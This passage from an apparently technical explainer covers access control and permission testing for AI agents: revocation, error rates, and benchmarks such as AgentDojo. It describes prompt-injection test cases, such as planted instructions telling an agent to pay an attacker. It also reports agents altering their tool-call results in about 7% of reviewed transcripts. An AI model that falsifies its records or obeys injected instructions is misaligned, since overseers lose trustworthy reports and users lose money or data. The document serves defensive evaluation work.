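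An agent's retries are harder to recognize than those of ordinary software. Zhou and Zhang point out that after a timeout, an agent may change the arguments, split the order or switch to another tool. If Agent A goes to a different shop, that shop will treat the order as new because it has never received `order-71`. The permission system should therefore keep the original reservation and allow another attempt under it only if that attempt can't create a second purchase.

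After a timeout, the order may never have arrived, may still be in progress or may have succeeded. Even a shop that blocks duplicates might not report which happened. The permission system has to query the shop about the original order or get a record that confirms the result. Until then, it should count the item as reserved. This can leave the user without the item for a while, but releasing the reservation early could lead to two purchases.

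### What withdrawing access can stop

Suppose Ana withdraws the agent's permission while the order's result is still unknown. The system should refuse to send the order again, but the shop may already be shipping the item. Zhou and Zhang explain that the effect of withdrawing access depends on how far each operation has progressed.

| Situation | Effect of withdrawing access | What else Ana may need |
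|---|---|---|
| The agent hasn't read the file yet | Blocks the read once the service stops accepting the token | Cancellation of the refresh token too |
| The agent has copied the file's contents | Doesn't affect the copy | Limits on where the copy may go, or its deletion |
| A message is waiting in the agent's own queue | Blocks it if the software checks permission again before sending | A record linking the message to the grant |
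| Another company is processing a request | Doesn't cancel the request | A cancellation by that company |
| The recipient has the message | Nothing | The recipient's cooperation |

In the first row, the agent may not lose access as soon as Ana clicks "disconnect". A service that checks only a token's signature and expiry date will accept the token until it expires. Short-lived tokens shorten this delay, and a service that looks up the grant on every request can avoid it. With SUDP, Ana can tell the custodian to stop, and the agent has no token of its own to keep using.

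Broad grants are also harder to withdraw. *Security Best Practices* notes that canceling a token with every permission interrupts all the work that depends on it, which may make people reluctant to cancel it. If Ana had given separate grants for her mail and her files, she could stop the agent from sending mail and let it finish adding up the invoices.

Withdrawing access has to apply to sub-agents too, but one sub-agent may work for several people. VERA, another system that Zhou and Zhang describe, records who delegated access to whom. If Ana and Ben have each authorized the same agent, it remains available under Ben's authorization after Ana withdraws hers. This protects Ben's work, but Ana shouldn't assume that the agent has stopped.

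Some products don't let users withdraw access. When Michael and Roesner tested Claude Cowork in late May and early June 2026, they found no way within the app to withdraw the folder permissions that older sessions kept. As far as they could determine, the only permanent remedies were the operating system's controls, where available, or uninstalling the app.

Only six of the 21 research systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed clearly let users change or withdraw permissions they had already given. Two of those six allow changes only between sessions, so a user who notices a problem halfway through a long job has to end the session before withdrawing the permission.

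## Measuring whether the permission system works

An agent may still have a permission after a user clicks the button to withdraw it. To find out, someone has to run the agent under a known grant and compare what happens with what the grant allows.

### Testing against a fixed grant

For the invoice task, a test could go like this:

1. Fix the grant before the first run. Ana lets the agent read this month's invoices and email the total to her accountant.
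2. List the permitted objects and effects. Here they are the 40 files dated this month, one address lookup, and one message to one recipient with no attachment. Everything else is out of scope.
3. Run ordinary tasks, including some with vague wording, and hostile tasks, in which a PDF contains a planted instruction or a tool tries to upload extra files.
4. Record every call the agent proposes, the system's decision, and any effect.
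5. Compare the decisions and effects with the list.

The list contains effects rather than steps because an agent can complete a task in several ways. Zhou and Zhang recommend this so that a test doesn't penalize an agent for choosing a different authorized plan.

The agent shouldn't keep its own record of calls and approvals. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation in which agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. The paper's method is to record calls and approvals in the part of the agent framework that every tool call passes through. That record still misses anything a tool does after it starts, so the tester should also compare the folder, the outbox and the network log before and after each run.

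Blocked calls belong in the record too. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) points out that a blocked command does no damage but shows that the agent tried to exceed its authority. *Access Control for Agentic AI* recommends counting a call as executed if it times out and its outcome is unknown.

### Withdrawing permission during a run

In some runs, the tester should withdraw or narrow the grant while the agent is working. *Access Control for Agentic AI* measures the time from the withdrawal to the last effect the system allowed under the old grant. In one scenario from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, the user cancels a task after 45 minutes, and the agent tries a database query five minutes later.

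The tester has to decide beforehand what should happen to queued work when permission is withdrawn. *Nexus* (2026) tested a system for running agents across several devices by interrupting the program that carries out commands and withdrawing the agent's permission. In all six such runs, the agent finished a read that was already waiting but failed before it could write anything. The system passes this test only if the rule lets queued reads finish after withdrawal.

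An agent may also stop because it notices the change, even if the system wouldn't have stopped it. To account for this, Santos-Grueiro ran the same tasks with and without a check at the moment of the write. Without such a comparison, a cautious agent can make a broken control look effective.

Tests of permission withdrawal need cases where the agent should keep its access as well as cases where it should lose it. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) pairs such cases. An agent has scheduled a data export, and the company then withdraws its grant to the agent's manager. If the agent's permission came only through the manager, the export must stop. If the company had also authorized the agent directly, the export may proceed. Before the withdrawal, the same people and agents have access in both cases, so a list of who has access isn't enough to determine whether the export should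 stop.

Four open-weight models judged 16 such pairs from a short extract of the events, and none got both answers right in more than two pairs. When the researchers also gave them the correct current decision, each got 15 or 16 pairs right. This is a good reason to have ordinary software work out whether a grant is still valid.

### Why one error rate means little

The comparison with the list gives two error rates:

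miss rate = out-of-scope calls allowed / all out-of-scope calls proposed

false-block rate = authorized calls blocked / all authorized calls proposed

A system can get a miss rate of zero by blocking everything, or a false-block rate of zero by allowing everything. If its decisions don't depend on the call it is judging, the two rates add up to 100%. For example, a system that blocks 30% of calls at random has a miss rate of 70% and a false-block rate of 30%. A total near 100% therefore means the check does little better than chance. For the three coding agents that Yang and colleagues tested on AmPermBench's original requests, the totals were 91%, 103% and 111%.

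*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows how a one-sided test can mislead. The benchmark has 135 pairs of scenarios. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same request, but the agent should carry it out in one and refuse it in the other. Without information about who had authorized what, ten frontier models carried out both requests in 55% of pairs and got both right in 5.8%. A test containing only the authorized scenarios would have made the models look much better.

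### How small error rates add up

For Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic reported a false-block rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%. In 500 authorized calls, the expected number of false blocks is 500 × 0.004 = 2. The probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.004)<sup>500</sup> ≈ 86.5%

If the agent makes three out-of-scope attempts, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.17)<sup>3</sup> ≈ 43%

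Because the 17% rate is imprecise, the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 66%.

Both probabilities assume that errors are independent and that the error rate is the same for every call. The expected number of false blocks, two, holds even without independence. Real errors often have a common cause. If the checker misreads the user's request, it may misjudge all three attempts in the same way. If its three answers always agreed, the chance that at least one attempt passes would stay at 17%. But the chance can also exceed 43%, because an agent can learn from each refusal.

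These rates also determine how useful the list of blocked calls is. If a job has 500 authorized calls and three out-of-scope ones, the checker will on average block two authorized calls and about 2.5 out-of-scope ones. Nearly half of the blocks the user reviews will be mistakes, even though the false-block rate is low.

Each approval in Yan's study took about eight seconds on average, so approving 200 calls by hand would take about 27 minutes. Reducing the number of prompts may save less time than expected. The group in the study with 44% fewer prompts spent only 16% less time.

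A test should therefore report several other measures with the error rates:

| Measure | How to count it | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Tasks with the correct result / all tasks | A system that is safe because it does little |
| Prompts per task | All prompts / completed tasks | Frequent interruptions |
| Human time | Setup, reading prompts and fixing false blocks | Work that moves from prompts to settings |
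| Delay | Extra time until the task ends | An agent that waits overnight for an answer |

Dividing by completed tasks matters because a system that gives up early would otherwise seem to need few prompts.

### What the agent could have done

An agent may behave well throughout a test and still have dangerous permissions. If the invoice agent never tries to open the payroll folder, its record is the same whether or not the system would have blocked the attempt. The tester can check by sending forbidden calls without waiting for the model to propose them.

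A grant can allow more access than the task needs. *Access Control for Agentic AI* suggests measuring how much of a grant the agent uses. In the earlier invoice example, the agent opened 16 files, which is 40% of the 40 files in the task grant but 0.7% of the 2,400 in the installation grant. A low share isn't always a fault, because the agent may need to search among more files than it opens.

Excess also changes as the task proceeds. *CreepScope* (2026) compares the permissions an agent can use at step *t*, called *A*<sub>*t*</sub>, with the minimum that each remaining step needs:

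excess = *A*<sub>*t*</sub> \ (*P*<sub>*t*</sub> ∪ *P*<sub>*t*+1</sub> ∪ … ∪ *P*<sub>*T*</sub>)

The backslash means "except for". After the agent has emailed the accountant, no steps remain, so any permission it still has is excess.

In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to three coding agents. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project, and worked out which ones each setting made possible and whose participation each outcome required. OpenCode's Plan mode restricts ordinary file editing, but it allowed the same 537 outcomes as the normal Build mode because the agent could still edit files through shell commands. Gemini CLI's Plan mode, which removes the shell, allowed only 76.

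In Codex, switching to Full Access barely changed the number of possible outcomes, from 597 to 599, but the share that the agent could bring about alone rose from 53% to 100%. Chen and colleagues measure whether an outcome requires a reviewer, not whether the reviewer makes good decisions, so the miss rate is still needed.

### What AgentDojo tests

Researchers have tested many of the systems described earlier on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates office, Slack, travel and banking environments with 97 user tasks. It pairs each task with every attacker goal for the same environment, producing 629 security cases. In one case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and a planted instruction tells it to send money to the attacker.

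AgentDojo reports how many tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, how many it completes under attack without harmful side effects, and how often the attacker succeeds. It scores each run with ordinary code that compares the environment before and after, because an attack might also mislead a model acting as judge.

These results are useful for studying prompt injection, but they don't include a miss rate for permissions. AgentDojo's tasks don't come with explicit grants, and its runs don't include withdrawn permissions or spending limits shared between agents. The attack success rate also excludes unauthorized actions that don't help the attacker.

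AgentDojo also stores one correct sequence of calls for each task. An agent can pass with a different sequence, but AgentDojo doesn't compare how much access each sequence needs. Uploading every invoice to an online service could earn the same score as adding them up locally. The stored sequence also helps determine where to plant attacks, so an agent that takes another route may never read the malicious text.

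A low attack success rate can have causes other than good protection. *Render Before Reading* (2026) found that under AgentDojo's default prompt, no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, but the agent often put off financial actions when the request lacked details. The researchers told the agent to act without asking for clarification so that they would not mistake inaction for security.

In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) found faults in the scoring too. Some attacks overwrote the bill that the agent was supposed to pay, which made the task impossible. One check failed the agent if the recipient got an extra message, even when the right one had arrived. Correcting such faults raised task completion under attack from 61% to 72%.

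They found a larger problem in ASB, which forced attackers' tools into the agent's selection and then counted their use as a successful attack. When the agent could choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 9%. So the 70.3% rate without protection in Progent's ASB test is probably a poor guide to how vulnerable the agent was.

Testing a defense only against fixed attacks can also make it look stronger than it is. Bhagwatkar and colleagues built a filter that rewrites tool results to remove planted instructions, and it stopped every standard AgentDojo attack. When they adapted the attacks to the filter, 30% succeeded in the Slack environment.

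### Comparing products

Yang and colleagues' first results cover too few actions to rank the three checkers clearly. Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35, and Codex's missed 78 of 84. The true miss rates could plausibly be 35–72% for Claude Code, 64–90% for Qwen Code and 85–97% for Codex. These ranges are too narrow if several actions came from the same task, because the checker's errors on those actions may be related. When Claude Code's checker judged the same actions again, its miss rate also varied, from 42% to 67%.

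Most of the out-of-scope labels depended on limits that nobody had stated, so the ranking partly reflects guesswork. A few were on harmless calls, such as an attempt to restart a service that didn't exist. Yang and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a miss rate also explain how they labeled the actions, which limits the request stated, and what the checker could read about the targets.

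Each checker also judged only the actions that its own agent proposed. On the same 128 tasks, Codex's agent proposed 84 out-of-scope actions and Claude Code's proposed 24. Codex's checker had a miss rate 1.7 times as high, but it let through six times as many of these actions, 78 compared with 13. A user who wants to know how much damage to expect needs the comparison of counts, because it also reflects how often each agent proposes out-of-scope actions. A developer choosing a checker should instead run the same recorded calls through every candidate. Such a replay can't show how an agent would respond to a block, so testing a whole product still requires complete runs.

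A very careful agent may make no out-of-scope calls, which leaves no way to calculate the checker's miss rate, the share of such calls it allows. This happened in Yang and colleagues' runs with stated limits. The tester then has to supply out-of-scope calls. If a checker blocks all 24 out-of-scope calls in a test, its true miss rate could still be about 12%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 independent out-of-scope calls with no misses.
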